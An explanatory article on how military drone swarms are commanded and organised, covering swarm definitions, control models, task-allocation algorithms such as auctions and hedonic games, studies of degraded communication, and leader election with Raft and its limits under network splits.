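# Self-organising teams and chains of command in military swarms

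## Swarm, command and hierarchy: what the words mean

A military swarm is a group of drones, boats or ground robots that coordinate among themselves while carrying out a task for a human commander. Engineers can design a swarm to divide itself into teams, pick a leader and replace that leader if the enemy destroys it. Armed forces want swarms because a swarm without a central leader holds up well under jamming and loses little when a few of its machines are destroyed, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out. They also have too few operators to give every machine its own pilot, and a swarm lets one person direct many machines.

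These terms are hard to define, so an invented example helps. One commander launches nine drones to search an area of land. Drones 1 to 6 carry cameras, and drones 7 to 9 relay radio messages between the camera drones and the commander. The commander's link to the group may fail at any time, and the drones must then continue the search or break it off without further orders.

### What counts as a swarm

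There is no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposed a working definition: a multi-robot system in which the "robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". This sets no minimum size. Some experts they cite would accept two robots, while others want at least 40. The British Army's recent trials used eight.

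The definition does require the robots to coordinate, which rules out much of what newspapers call swarms. The Lowy Institute lists strikes on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields that the press described as swarm attacks, although the drones did not communicate or cooperate. Drone light shows usually do not qualify either. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation, but an external computer commanded each one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an observer who does not know the algorithms may be unable to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that ignore one another.

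The nine drones are a mass launch if they simply fly paths their commander loaded before take-off, and a swarm if they coordinate by radio during the flight, for example to cover drone 3's strip of ground after it crashes.

Software on the commander's side can produce a similar effect in a different way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates routes for the whole group, and the drones fly them without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. This is orchestration software, which turns an operator's intent into tasks and divides them among machines. It reduces the number of operators needed, and the drones keep flying under jamming, but the program does the organising, so the group need not organise itself.

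Experts disagree more about whether groups with rehearsed roles are swarms. Some call them teams and compare them to a wolf pack or a basketball side, because each member is sophisticated, knows the common plan and can anticipate what the others will do, so the group needs few messages. Others told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that separating teams from swarms is unhelpful or confusing. A rehearsed group can meet the UNIDIR definition of a swarm, which requires only coordination towards a goal. In robotics, "team" or "coalition" can also mean a subset of units that takes on one task together, and a swarm may contain several teams at once. For example, drones 1, 2 and 7 might form a team to inspect a bridge.

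*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) defines a swarm much more strictly. It contrasts two imaginary forces of 500 drones. The Blue drones manoeuvre in perfect formation under one operator, and each picks a nearby target for itself. The Red drones share a picture of the battle over short-range links and jointly assign one drone to each target, even when jamming has cut them off from headquarters. Only Red counts as a swarm, because the definition excludes any group that depends on a central controller or a designated leader. Bates and Quick say they have seen no real swarm anywhere. Their distinction between shared and central decision-making is useful, but their definition is too narrow for studying chains of command because it excludes most groups that have one. Bates also runs a company that licenses the kind of software the article recommends buying. A British Army brigadier,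 quoted in an announcement by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, emphasised human command instead, describing true swarms as groups of robots that people command as collaborative groups.

"Swarming" is also the name of a much older tactic that does not require robots. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000) describes it as striking from all directions with small, dispersed, networked units, and lists it with melee, massing and manoeuvre as one of four basic ways to fight.

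### Command, control and coordination

Military doctrine distinguishes command from control. In the definitions that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli collect, command is the authority that a member of the armed forces holds to direct, coordinate and control forces, including the power to assign missions to subordinates. Control is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, along with the responsibility for implementing orders. Put simply, command means deciding what is to be done, and control means getting it done by passing on the decision, organising the work, watching the result and reporting back. The report then informs the next decision.

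Both definitions assume that people exercise command and control. A drone that allots search strips to eight others does part of the work of control, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that a swarm in flight could be said to exercise "tactical control", the detailed, local direction of movements, over its own elements. But neither the drone nor the swarm holds command in the doctrinal sense, because people set the objective, gather the intelligence and decide which weapons to use under which conditions before launch. A leader inside a swarm is therefore only a unit whose messages or movements other units follow.

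Engineers use the same words a little differently, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli sort their usage under three headings:

- Command covers the orders people give. A commander can name a task in simple terms, such as going to an area and photographing it. Or the commander picks one behaviour from a library stored on every robot, approves a plan that the robots propose, or only sets limits of space and time. Planners for an early American test of 103 small drones asked for a flight plan for each one and had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead.
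- Control covers the architecture that distributes tasks inside the swarm. Orders may go to one robot, to several squad leaders or to all the robots at once.
- Coordination covers how the robots then carry out the tasks together, for example by following a leader or by voting.

Telling the nine drones to "search this valley until noon" is command. The arrangement by which the order goes first to drone 7, which passes it to the others, is control. When drones 2 and 3 agree which of them will search the river bank, they are coordinating.

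### Four models of swarm control

The best-known classification is older. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, orders the possibilities from most to least centralised.

Under centralised control, every drone sends its information to a central planner, which tasks each drone individually. Drone 7 could be that planner, with the other eight reporting to it. Hierarchical control adds intermediate leaders. Drones 7, 8 and 9 might each direct two camera drones and report to a higher controller. In coordination by consensus, the drones exchange messages until they converge on a solution, by voting or by auction, so a strip of ground might go to whichever camera drone can reach it most easily. Emergent coordination needs no direct messages. Each drone reacts to what it observes of the others, as birds in a flock do, or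 to marks others have left in the environment, as termites do when they build. A camera drone that turns away whenever it detects another nearby helps to spread the search over the valley, although nobody has assigned it a strip.

| Model | Speed | Robustness | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Finds a workable plan quickly if bandwidth is high; detailed plans age badly when the situation changes | Weak: losing the controller can cripple the whole group | Highest |
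| Hierarchical | Plans quickly, and squad leaders react locally; orders take longer to arrive as the group grows | Better under disrupted communications, though leaders remain weak points | Probably below centralised |
| By consensus | May need several rounds of messages to settle; does not wait for a centre | No central controller to lose; works with low bandwidth | Lower, since the result depends on votes or bids in the field |
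| Emergent | Reacts fast locally; may take many rounds to reach a good overall solution | Strongest against jamming, as there are no direct messages to jam | Lowest |

These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured them. Scharre argued from examples. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli drew on the literature, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists. Their comparison of architectures supports much of the predictability column, though they present their rankings as relative. They find that simpler architectures are generally easier to predict, which is why hierarchical control ranks below centralised control in that column.

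"Speed" can refer to at least three different delays. The first is the time it takes to produce a decent plan for all nine drones, and a central planner may be the quickest at this. The second is the time a drone takes to dodge a threat, which is shorter when the drone reacts on its own. The third, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use, is the time between the commander's order and the swarm's action. By that measure they favour architectures in which the order goes to the whole swarm at once and no robot has to translate it for the rest. A decentralised swarm can therefore be faster by the second and third measures but slower by the first.

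The UNIDIR study also reorganises Scharre's list. It keeps centralised and hierarchical control as architectures and adds two more. In "ensemble-level" control, the commander broadcasts one order and each robot works out its own part. In "behavioural" control, the order calls up a stored behaviour. The study classes consensus and emergent coordination separately, as forms of coordination. This allows mixtures, so a swarm might share data by consensus and still follow a leader along its route. Scharre himself expected the best swarms to change model in flight, switching to local decisions when they lose bandwidth.

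### Self-organisation is not emergence

Writers on swarms often treat "self-organisation" and "emergence" as synonyms. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, reviewed how researchers had used the two words and proposed separate definitions. A system is self-organising if it can "acquire and maintain structure" without control from outside. It shows emergence if interactions between its parts produce a coherent pattern in the whole that is new, in the sense that no part contains an explicit representation of it. The pattern is still implicit in how the parts behave, but finding it requires studying them in their setting. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), a survey, calls this definition of emergence an accepted one but says in the same passage that there is no consensus on a clear definition.

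In a swarm, self-organisation is order that arises from exchanges between members, without a controller directing each one. Emergence is a pattern across the whole group that is not written into any member's rules.

Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. De Wolf and Holvoet's example of self-organisation without emergence is a group with a single controlling agent, which the group replaces by election when another agent becomes more suitable. The group reorganises itself, but the controller holds an explicit plan for the whole, and no property of the result is new relative to the parts. Their example of emergence without self-organisation is the volume of a gas, which results from attraction and repulsion between particles and belongs to no single particle. The gas is not self-organising because it is in a steady state, in which particles change places but the amount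 of structure stays the same.

Whether a group organises itself also depends on what we include in it. De Wolf and Holvoet allow a self-organising system to receive data from outside, but not instructions. If the system is only the nine drones, they still organise themselves when the commander sends a weather report, but not when the commander orders them to make drone 5 the leader. If the system also includes the commander, that order is part of its own organisation. Claims that a swarm "organises itself" are therefore hard to assess unless we know whether the system includes the commander.

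### Three kinds of hierarchy

These terms don't specify how a unit comes to be in charge. In Scharre's hierarchical model, instructions pass from higher controllers through squad leaders to individual drones. The commander could appoint those squad leaders, a software rule could select them, or they could emerge without anyone planning it. Three questions distinguish these possibilities.

| | Who defined the posts? | Who chose the holders? | Who can change them during the mission? |
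|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hierarchy | Designers or the commander, before launch | The same people, before launch | No one |
| Hierarchy set by rule | Designers, who also wrote the rule for filling the posts | The units, by applying the rule in the field | The units, when the rule calls for it |
| Emergent hierarchy | No one | No one; some units come to steer others through interaction or learning | No one by decision; the pattern may shift as interaction continues |

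In a fixed hierarchy, drone 7 leads the search because the commander made it leader before launch. If drone 7 is lost, no other drone replaces it as leader.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give two simple examples of a hierarchy set by rule, both meant to keep a centralised swarm going after it loses its controller. One gives control to the robot with the lowest tail number, the other to the robot flying highest. Under the tail-number rule, drone 1 leads first and drone 2 takes over if drone 1 is lost, so the designers can set the whole order of succession in advance, but not its timing. Under the altitude rule, the successor depends on where the drones are when the leader is lost. Under either rule, the successor must be able to do the job, so if only the three relays carry the planning software, only those three can lead.

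An emergent hierarchy forms without such a rule. Suppose the programs on all nine drones mention no leader, but drone 4 happens to have slightly better radio reception. Its reports arrive first, so the others adjust to it more often, and after an hour it steers the search. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) describes the general mechanism, in which repeated interaction amplifies small initial differences until the ranking is stable.

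De Wolf and Holvoet's distinction between self-organisation and emergence fits these cases closely. A fixed hierarchy is neither self-organised nor emergent. A hierarchy set by rule is self-organised but not emergent, because its posts are written explicitly into every unit's software. Describing a swarm that elects its leader as showing "emergent command" therefore confuses the two terms. The mistake matters in practice because an engineer can inspect an election rule before launch, but has no such text to check for drone 4's influence.

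A written rule can still go wrong. Suppose a ridge causes a network split, a loss of links that leaves two or more groups unable to reach each other, and drones 1 to 5 are cut off from drones 6 to 9. Drones 1 to 5 keep drone 1 as leader. The other four receive no signal from it, apply the tail-number rule and follow drone 6, so the swarm now has two leaders, each correctly chosen under the rule. Designers can guard against this with a quorum, the number of units that must agree before a decision counts. If five of the nine must confirm a leader, the smaller group cannot choose its own. A quorum gives less protection against a Byzantine unit, a faulty or captured member that may send false or conflicting messages, such as backing drone 1 in one message and drone 6 in the next. Designers can also impose a bound, a limit on the group's behaviour that holds however the group is organised. For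 example, a rule on board each drone could stop it from crossing the edge of the search area, whichever drone is leading and whatever that leader orders.

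## How units divide themselves into teams

A swarm has to form squads before it can have squad leaders. The nine drones over the valley must decide which of them will inspect the bridge, which will search the river bank and which will relay radio messages, and they must decide again if one crashes. Researchers call this task allocation, or coalition formation when several units can share a task.

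### The problem in exact terms

The problem starts from a set of units, a set of tasks and a value for every possible team on every task. The value v(S, t) is a number that designers define, such as the area that team S can photograph on task t in an hour, minus a charge for fuel. What the swarm has to find is a division that places each unit in exactly one team. A team may contain a single drone, and some drones may stay idle. The worth of a division is the sum of its teams' values:

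V = v(S₁, t₁) + v(S₂, t₂) + … + v(Sₘ, tₘ)

The best division is the one with the largest V.

Adding up the values like this works only if a team's value does not depend on what the other teams do, as Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998) point out in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*. Two teams that compete for the same radio channel violate this condition. The problem would be trivial if merging two teams never reduced their combined value, because the best division would then be one big team. In practice, larger teams use more time and bandwidth for coordination, so only some mergers are worthwhile.

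The obvious method is to check every possible division and keep the best. Three drones can be divided in only five ways: all together, all apart, or one of three ways to pair two and leave one out. Each additional drone can join any existing team or start its own, so the count grows quickly. There are 21,147 possible divisions for nine drones, about 1.4 billion for 15 and about 52 trillion for 20. At a million divisions a second, a computer would need 23 minutes for 15 drones and about 20 months for 20. Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit of this method at roughly 15 units. Matching teams to named tasks increases the number of possibilities further. With three tasks and the option of staying idle, nine drones have 4⁹, or 262,144, possible assignments.

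Sandholm and colleagues proved that a swarm that checks only some of the divisions must still check a minimum number to guarantee a decent one. Any team left unchecked could be enormously valuable, so the search has to include every possible team at least once. For n units that takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, which is 256 for nine drones and more than half a billion for 30. After the 256 checks for nine drones, the best division could still be worth nine times the best one found. Checking one more division, with every drone on its own, cuts that factor to five.

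This result holds whatever pattern the values follow. Methods that give stronger guarantees with less computation assume some regularity in the values, for instance that a second camera at the bridge adds less than the first did. Whether such a guarantee holds for a real swarm therefore depends largely on whether its tasks have the assumed regularity.

### Tendering: the contract net

One of the oldest methods imitates a call for tenders. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers and demonstrated it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped road traffic. Applied to the drones, it works like this:

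1. **Announce.** A drone with a task to give away becomes the manager of that task and broadcasts a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Drone 7 might announce an inspection of the bridge, open to camera drones in the northern half of the valley, with bids to state position and battery charge.
2. **Bid.** Each free drone that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the one that suits it best.
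3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. It can do so as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or wait for the deadline.

A manager can also pick several bidders. In Smith's sensor network, managers selected a set of sensors that covered their area with a suitable mix of types. Similarly, drone 7 could choose drones 1 and 2 for opposite ends of the bridge, and awarding them the task would create a team.

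Smith's protocol does not guarantee any share of the best possible value, because the result depends on the order in which tasks arrive. Suppose drone 2 has the only thermal camera. It wins the bridge contract, which any camera could have handled, and a minute later drone 8 announces a task that needs thermal images.

The protocol tolerates late bids well, since they can at worst lead to a poorer choice of contractor. It copes less well with jamming, because Smith assumed that every node could reach every other and that a lower layer of software delivered messages reliably. If drone 7's award to drone 2 is lost and nothing checks for receipt, drone 7 treats the bridge as covered while drone 2 keeps waiting for work.

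### Bidding without a manager: the bundle algorithm

Units can auction tasks among themselves without a central auctioneer if each one keeps a record of the bids. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two algorithms that work this way. In the simpler one, each unit takes one task at a time. The other, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, lets each unit queue several tasks and has become a standard benchmark for new methods. Both are examples of what Scharre called coordination by consensus.

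Each drone stores a table listing the highest bid it knows of for each task and the bidder. It then repeats two phases.

In the first phase, each unit builds its bundle, an ordered list of tasks. Its bid for a task not yet on the list is the amount its score would rise if it inserted the task at the best point in its route. It considers only the tasks where its bid beats the one in its table, and adds the task with its highest bid. It repeats this until the list is full or it can't win any more tasks.

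In the second phase, each drone exchanges tables with its neighbours, and higher bids overwrite lower ones. A drone that is outbid drops the task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would also fly to the lost task. It then goes back to adding tasks. The auction ends when the tables stop changing.

Choi and colleagues proved that the process ends with no two drones holding the same task. No drone can beat the highest bid, so that bid is final once it has reached every drone. The next highest then becomes final in the same way, and so on. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of awards times the longest chain of relays between two drones.

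They also proved that the total score is at least half of the best possible total. Both proofs assume diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable because the drone has already taken on another. Photographs of both banks of a river violate this condition if they are useful only as a pair. The minimum score also depends on the drones scoring tasks accurately. The assignments stay free of conflict even when the drones disagree about the situation, because they only have to agree on the bids.

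The basic algorithm assigns each task to only one unit. A designer can still use two drones to inspect a bridge by splitting the inspection into a camera task and a relay task. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the consensus-based grouping algorithm, an extension for tasks that need more than one unit.

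### An auction worked by hand

Drones 1, 2 and 3 have to divide a ridge, a river bank and a wood between them, one area each. The numbers below are their invented bids, and a higher bid is better.

| | Ridge | River bank | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Drone 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Drone 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

In round one, all three drones bid for the ridge because it is each drone's best area. They exchange tables, drone 1 wins with a bid of 9, and the other two give up the ridge. In round two, drones 2 and 3 both bid for the river bank, and drone 3 wins by 6 to 4. In round three, drone 2 takes the wood with a bid of 3. The winning bids total 18.

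A planner using the whole table would do better by sending drone 1 to the river bank, drone 2 to the ridge and drone 3 to the wood, for a total of 21. The auction did not produce this assignment because drone 1 won the ridge with its bid of 9, leaving drone 2 with no good alternative.

The example also shows why the auction's total is always at least half the best possible total. Giving the ridge to drone 1 rules out at most two awards in the best division: the one that sends drone 1 elsewhere and the one that gives the ridge to another drone. Neither can be worth more than 9, or the auction would have made that award first. The same reasoning applies to each later award.

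Suppose that jamming destroys drone 1's message to drone 2 in round one. Drone 2 has only its own bid of 8 and drone 3's bid of 7, so it records itself as the winner of the ridge. Drone 3 has received both rival bids, so it moves on to the river bank, where it now has no competition. No drone bids for the wood. If the drones set off at this point, drones 1 and 2 both search the ridge and none searches the wood.

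One more exchange corrects the mistake. Drone 3's next table lists drone 1 as holder of the ridge at 9, so drone 2 gives up the ridge, sees that it cannot beat drone 3's 6 for the river bank and takes the wood. This works only if drone 3 is in range of both other drones and all three keep exchanging tables before they act. To save bandwidth, some versions send only the entries that have changed, so drone 3 may report drone 1's win only once. If that message is also lost, drone 2's mistake can last until something else changes. The method also assumes honest bids, and a captured drone could bid 100 for every area and search none of them.

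### Choosing teams as a game

*Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017) describes a method in which each unit picks its own team, without bidding. The method is designed for swarms with more units than tasks, where several units share a task and each works on only one.

Each drone's program scores every combination of a task and a team size. The drone "prefers" whichever combination scores highest for itself, whatever the effect on the others. It needs nobody's permission to change teams and only has to announce the change. The steps are:

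1. Each drone keeps a copy of the current division, with a counter of how many times someone has changed it and a random number drawn at the latest change.
2. It checks what it would score in each other team if everyone else stayed put, and moves if one of them beats its present team.
3. After a move it raises the counter by one, draws a new random number and sends its copy to its neighbours.
4. A drone that receives a copy with a higher counter adopts it in place of its own and checks again. If the counters are equal, the higher random number wins.

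The process stops when no drone can raise its score by moving alone. Game theorists call such a division Nash stable.

For example, six camera drones might divide themselves between a river search worth 12 points and a ridge search worth 6, with each team sharing its points equally. If all six start at the river, each scores 2. One drone moves to the ridge and scores 6. A second also moves, because it would score 3 on the ridge but only 2.4 at the river. The river team now has four members and the ridge team two, and every drone scores 3. Another drone moving to the ridge would score only 2, so the game ends after two moves.

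The proof that the process always ends requires that a drone's score for a given task never rises when more drones join. Suppose the existing drones have settled and a newcomer arrives. It joins a team and may push out one member, which joins another team and may do the same there. A drone that has displaced another has no reason to move again, so each newcomer sets off at most as many moves as there are drones present. Adding the drones one by one therefore takes at most n(n + 1)/2 moves, or 45 for nine drones. If a team's total value also never falls when a member joins, the final division is worth at least half as much as the best possible one.

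The condition is reasonable for searching, where drones get in one another's way. It fails for tasks that a single unit cannot do alone, such as locating a radio transmitter by taking bearings from two points. Jang and colleagues handle minimum team sizes by giving drones an artificially high score for joining an understaffed task. This fills every team to its minimum as long as there are enough drones, but it weakens the guarantee of quality.

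In the simulations, results were usually well above the guaranteed half of the optimum. With 12 units and three tasks, where the optimum could be found by checking every possibility, the game came close to it in almost all of 100 runs. With 80 to 320 units the optimum could not be found, but a lower limit calculated for each result averaged above 60 to 70%. The method also handled losses well. When the simulation removed up to half of 160 units, the survivors needed fewer extra moves to settle than the group needed to absorb newcomers, because a departure leaves the remaining members of a team better off.

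### What happens when links fail

The bundle algorithm and the team-choice game both allow radio links to change or drop, but assume that the links present over any limited stretch of time together connect the whole network. Every message then eventually reaches everyone. If the network stays split, neither proof holds. Each side settles on its own division, and both may send a drone to the same place. When the two sides of a team-choice game reconnect, step 4 keeps the division with more recorded changes, which is not necessarily the better one.

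Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots that had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. They compared six leaderless methods of assigning the targets over 500 layouts, with perfect radio and with 24 kinds of interference. In the settings with a fixed loss rate, interference destroyed up to 70% of messages.

In one experiment the robots stood still and negotiated for up to 500 rounds. Lott and Honary called the result viable if every target appeared on exactly one robot's route, and stable if it then stayed unchanged through a series of further rounds. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts.

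| Method | Viable / stable, no loss | Viable / stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle algorithm, asynchronous version | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| Performance Impact: robots trade tasks according to the travel each adds | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| Genetic search: robots evolve complete team plans and swap them | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
| Hybrid: robots predict their peers' plans and correct mismatches | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
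| Matching: every robot solves the whole assignment itself | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The matching method scored perfectly because all the robots began with the same correct list of targets and starting positions, and each ran the same calculation. They reached the same answer without sending any negotiating messages that interference could block. The hybrid method also benefits from shared information, which lets each robot work out what its peers will probably do. A swarm whose members had seen different things, or had lost track of one another, would not start with this shared information.

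When the robots moved and negotiated at the same time, failure was milder. They kept correcting the division as they went, and their mistakes led to wasted trips. Averaged over all the interference settings, the better methods sent a robot to an already visited target between one and two times per mission, while Performance Impact did so 3.4 times when set to minimise total travel. With 40% of messages lost, the longest route under genetic search grew by only about 11%, from 21.9 to 24.4 steps. So a method that almost never settles on a plan in advance can still get the job done, provided a second visit to the same place does no harm, which is true of a search but much less true of a strike.

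When a swarm splits, no messages pass between the groups, whereas random message loss still lets some through. Liu and Zhang (2026) studied splits in *CC-OPI*, using simulated rescue missions in which 6 to 16 drones delivered food or medicine against deadlines and could communicate only within 250 metres of each other. The drones' own movements kept breaking the swarm into isolated groups. Liu and Zhang's method penalises tasks far from a drone's home region, so that isolated groups are less likely to chase the same distant task. It also stops a drone from abandoning a delivery it has nearly reached when a higher bid arrives.

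The drones completed about 80% of tasks, about 20 percentage points more than with older methods that settle the whole plan before take-off. They completed about seven points more than when they replanned in flight using the bidding rules of the bundle algorithm or Performance Impact. Replanning in flight therefore accounted for roughly 13 of the 20 points, and the new rules for only seven. The higher completion rate came with more messages and some redundant travel.

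*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies the bundle algorithm's exchange of bids as a possible bottleneck when groups are large or bandwidth is limited. A military swarm has to expect limited bandwidth when it is being jammed.

These results come from simulations with at most 16 units and no opponent, and Lott and Honary did not subject collision-avoidance messages to loss. Each task in both studies needed only one robot, so the studies show how well a swarm shares out work under bad radio conditions but provide much less evidence about whether it can assemble a team of three at the right place and time.

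### Teams without leaders

Units can divide the work without anyone in charge. In the hand-worked auction, all three drones ran the same program and kept the same kind of table. Drone 1 got the ridge because it bid 9, but this gave it no authority over drones 2 and 3. The six camera drones in the team-choice game formed a team of four and a team of two, and neither team had a leader. If a team needs a leader, for example to time a joint approach, the designers have to add a separate rule for choosing one.

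The contract net is different because a manager monitors the contractor's work and processes the results. Smith stressed that nodes are not permanently tied to a control hierarchy, since the roles of manager and contractor last for one task. Drone 7 can manage the bridge inspection while it works as a contractor for drone 8. But a contractor may split its task and contract the parts out to other drones, which Smith noted produces a control hierarchy. In the previous section's terms, this hierarchy is set by rule, because the protocol defines the roles and the drones fill them through bids and awards.

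The difference shows when a drone crashes. If drone 3 crashes after the auction, the river bank goes unsearched until the other drones detect the loss, but drones 1 and 2 carry on with their own areas. If drone 7 crashes while managing the bridge inspection, drones 1 and 2 may still be taking photographs with no manager to collect them.

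## How units choose leaders and build a chain of command by rule

If drone 7 crashes during the bridge inspection, the other drones have to detect the loss and agree on a replacement. Computer engineers face the same problem, because many systems that run on several servers put one server in charge. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents one solution, an algorithm called Raft. Raft was designed for servers, but the same steps would work for the nine drones.

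### Electing one leader

Under Raft, each unit is at any moment a leader, a follower or a candidate. An election goes like this:

1. The leader sends a short signal to every follower at regular intervals.
2. Each follower runs a timer of random length, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and restarts it whenever a signal arrives. If the timer runs out, the follower treats the leader as lost and becomes a candidate.
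3. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term begins with an election. The candidate raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks every other unit for its vote.
4. Each unit has one vote per term and gives it to the first eligible candidate that asks.
5. A candidate with votes from a majority of the whole group becomes leader and starts sending signals. If it receives a signal from a leader with the same or a higher term number, it goes back to following. If neither happens before its timer runs out, it draws a new random wait and starts another term.

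Suppose drone 7 leads in term 4 and crashes. Drone 3 has drawn the shortest wait, so it requests votes in term 5 while the other timers are still running. Its own vote and four others give it a majority of five out of nine, so it becomes leader. If drones 3 and 5 had drawn almost the same wait, each might have collected four of the eight surviving votes. Term 5 would then have ended without a leader, and the drones would have held another election in term 6.

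Two drones can't both win the same term, because together they would need ten votes from nine drones. Each drone saves its vote to permanent storage before it replies, so a drone that restarts during an election can't vote twice.

Term numbers prevent a returning leader from resuming command under its old term. If drone 7 had only lost its radio link temporarily, it would return still sending signals as leader of term 4. The others would reject those signals, and drone 7 would read the higher term number in their replies and become a follower.

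Raft also protects the old leader's orders once they are committed, meaning that the leader has stored them on a majority of the units. Every unit keeps a log of orders and refuses to vote for any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Suppose the commander tells drone 7 to end the search at eleven instead of noon, and drone 7 copies the order to four other drones before it crashes. Four of the eight survivors hold the order. A drone without it can collect at most four votes, one short of a majority of the original nine, so the next leader must be one that has it. If drone 7 had copied the order to only two others, it might have been lost. The lack of confirmation would at least have warned the commander, because a Raft leader confirms an order only after it is committed.

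Ongaro and Ousterhout first planned to rank the servers and have lower-ranked candidates give way to higher-ranked ones, much like the tail-number rule. But if the higher-ranked server then failed, a lower-ranked one had to stand again, and doing so too soon could undo progress towards electing a leader. Each time they adjusted the rule, new special cases appeared, so they switched to random waits. With random waits, a swarm's designers can promise before launch that no term will have two leaders, but they can't tell the commander which drone will lead or which will succeed it.

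### What no election can guarantee

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved a limit on all such methods in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). They showed that no deterministic program, meaning one that always responds in the same way to the same messages in the same order, can guarantee that a group will reach agreement if messages may take any length of time and even one member may crash. This holds even if every message eventually arrives.

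Drones electing a leader cannot tell a crashed drone from one whose messages are slow. Suppose four of nine drones have voted for drone 3, four have voted for drone 5, and the ninth vote has not arrived. If the ninth drone has crashed and the others wait for its vote, they wait for ever. If they vote again instead, the same thing can happen in the next round. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that, for every program that avoids contradictory decisions, some sequence of delays prevents a decision indefinitely.

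Such a sequence may be very unlikely, but the theorem rules out a program that never produces two conflicting decisions and is also certain to finish. It does not mean that a group will end up with two leaders. Raft gives up the certainty of finishing. Ongaro and Ousterhout require that late, lost or reordered messages never lead to two winners in one term, but accept that the group may have no leader while messages are slow.

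In practice, timers and random waits make long delays rare. The timers rely on messages usually arriving within a known time. If messages take longer, a follower may call an unnecessary election, but that election still can't have two winners. The random waits break ties. If one election in ten ended in a tie, independently of the others, six ties in a row would happen one time in a million. But random waits help only while messages get through, and a jammer that delays every message past the timers can stop the group from electing anyone.

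### How long the group has no leader

Ongaro and Ousterhout measured the delay by repeatedly crashing the leader of a group of five servers, under conditions that made ties likely. One round of messages took about 15 milliseconds. When every timer was set to 150 milliseconds, an election consistently took more than ten seconds because the servers kept tying. Spreading the timers over a range of 5 milliseconds cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With a range of 50 milliseconds, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds. Groups of nine servers gave similar results.

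Shorter timers give faster elections. With waits of 12 to 24 milliseconds, the servers replaced a leader in 35 milliseconds on average. Below that, followers began to call elections before a working leader could get its signal to them. Ongaro and Ousterhout therefore set two conditions:

time for a round of messages ≪ length of the timer ≪ average time between failures of one unit

The first gap should be about a factor of ten and the second a few factors of ten. Servers easily meet both conditions because they typically run for months between failures.

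A swarm in combat has much narrower timing margins. Suppose jamming stretches a round of messages to 200 milliseconds. The timers then need to be about two seconds long, and the swarm has no leader for roughly that long each time it loses one. If drones must last 1,000 times as long as the timers, each has to survive more than half an hour on average. Small drones under fire may not last that long, so a swarm could spend a good part of its mission electing leaders. The times measured on servers show that the method is quick on a good network, but not how quick it would be over a jammed radio link.

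### Five against four

Under Raft, a candidate needs votes from a majority of the swarm, or five of the nine drones, to become leader. When the ridge from the first section cuts drones 1 to 5 off from drones 6 to 9, the group of four keeps calling elections that no candidate can win.

If drone 1 was already leading, the larger group carries on as before. If drone 7 was leading, drones 1 to 5 stop receiving its signals and elect, say, drone 3 in term 5. Drone 7 gets no news of the election and still acts as leader of term 4 for drones 6, 8 and 9, so the swarm has two leaders at once, each from a different term. Drone 7 can't commit any new order, because it can store it on only four drones. This protects the swarm only if followers wait for an order to be committed before they act on it. If drone 7 also sends steering instructions that its followers obey at once, they will keep following those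 instructions. Designers can prevent this by making a leader step down when it loses contact with a majority.

Now one of the five drones crashes. Eight drones are still flying, in two groups of four, and neither group can elect a leader. The designers could require only a majority of the drones in radio contact, but then each group would elect its own leader.

| Situation | Five of the original nine must agree | A majority of the drones in contact must agree |
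|---|---|---|
| All nine in contact | One leader | One leader |
| Groups of five and four | One leader, in the group of five | Two leaders |
| Groups of four and four | No leader | Two leaders |
| Three groups of three | No leader | Three leaders |

A better voting rule can't remove this choice. Each group of four gets no answer from the other five drones and can't tell whether they have crashed or are behind the ridge. A rule that lets any four survivors elect a leader after five crashes must also let each group of four elect its own leader after a split.

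The designers can favour one side in advance. For example, they could give drone 1 three votes, which makes eleven votes in total and a majority of six. Drone 1 and any three others could then elect a leader, but a group without drone 1 would need six members, so the swarm would cope worse if drone 1 crashed.

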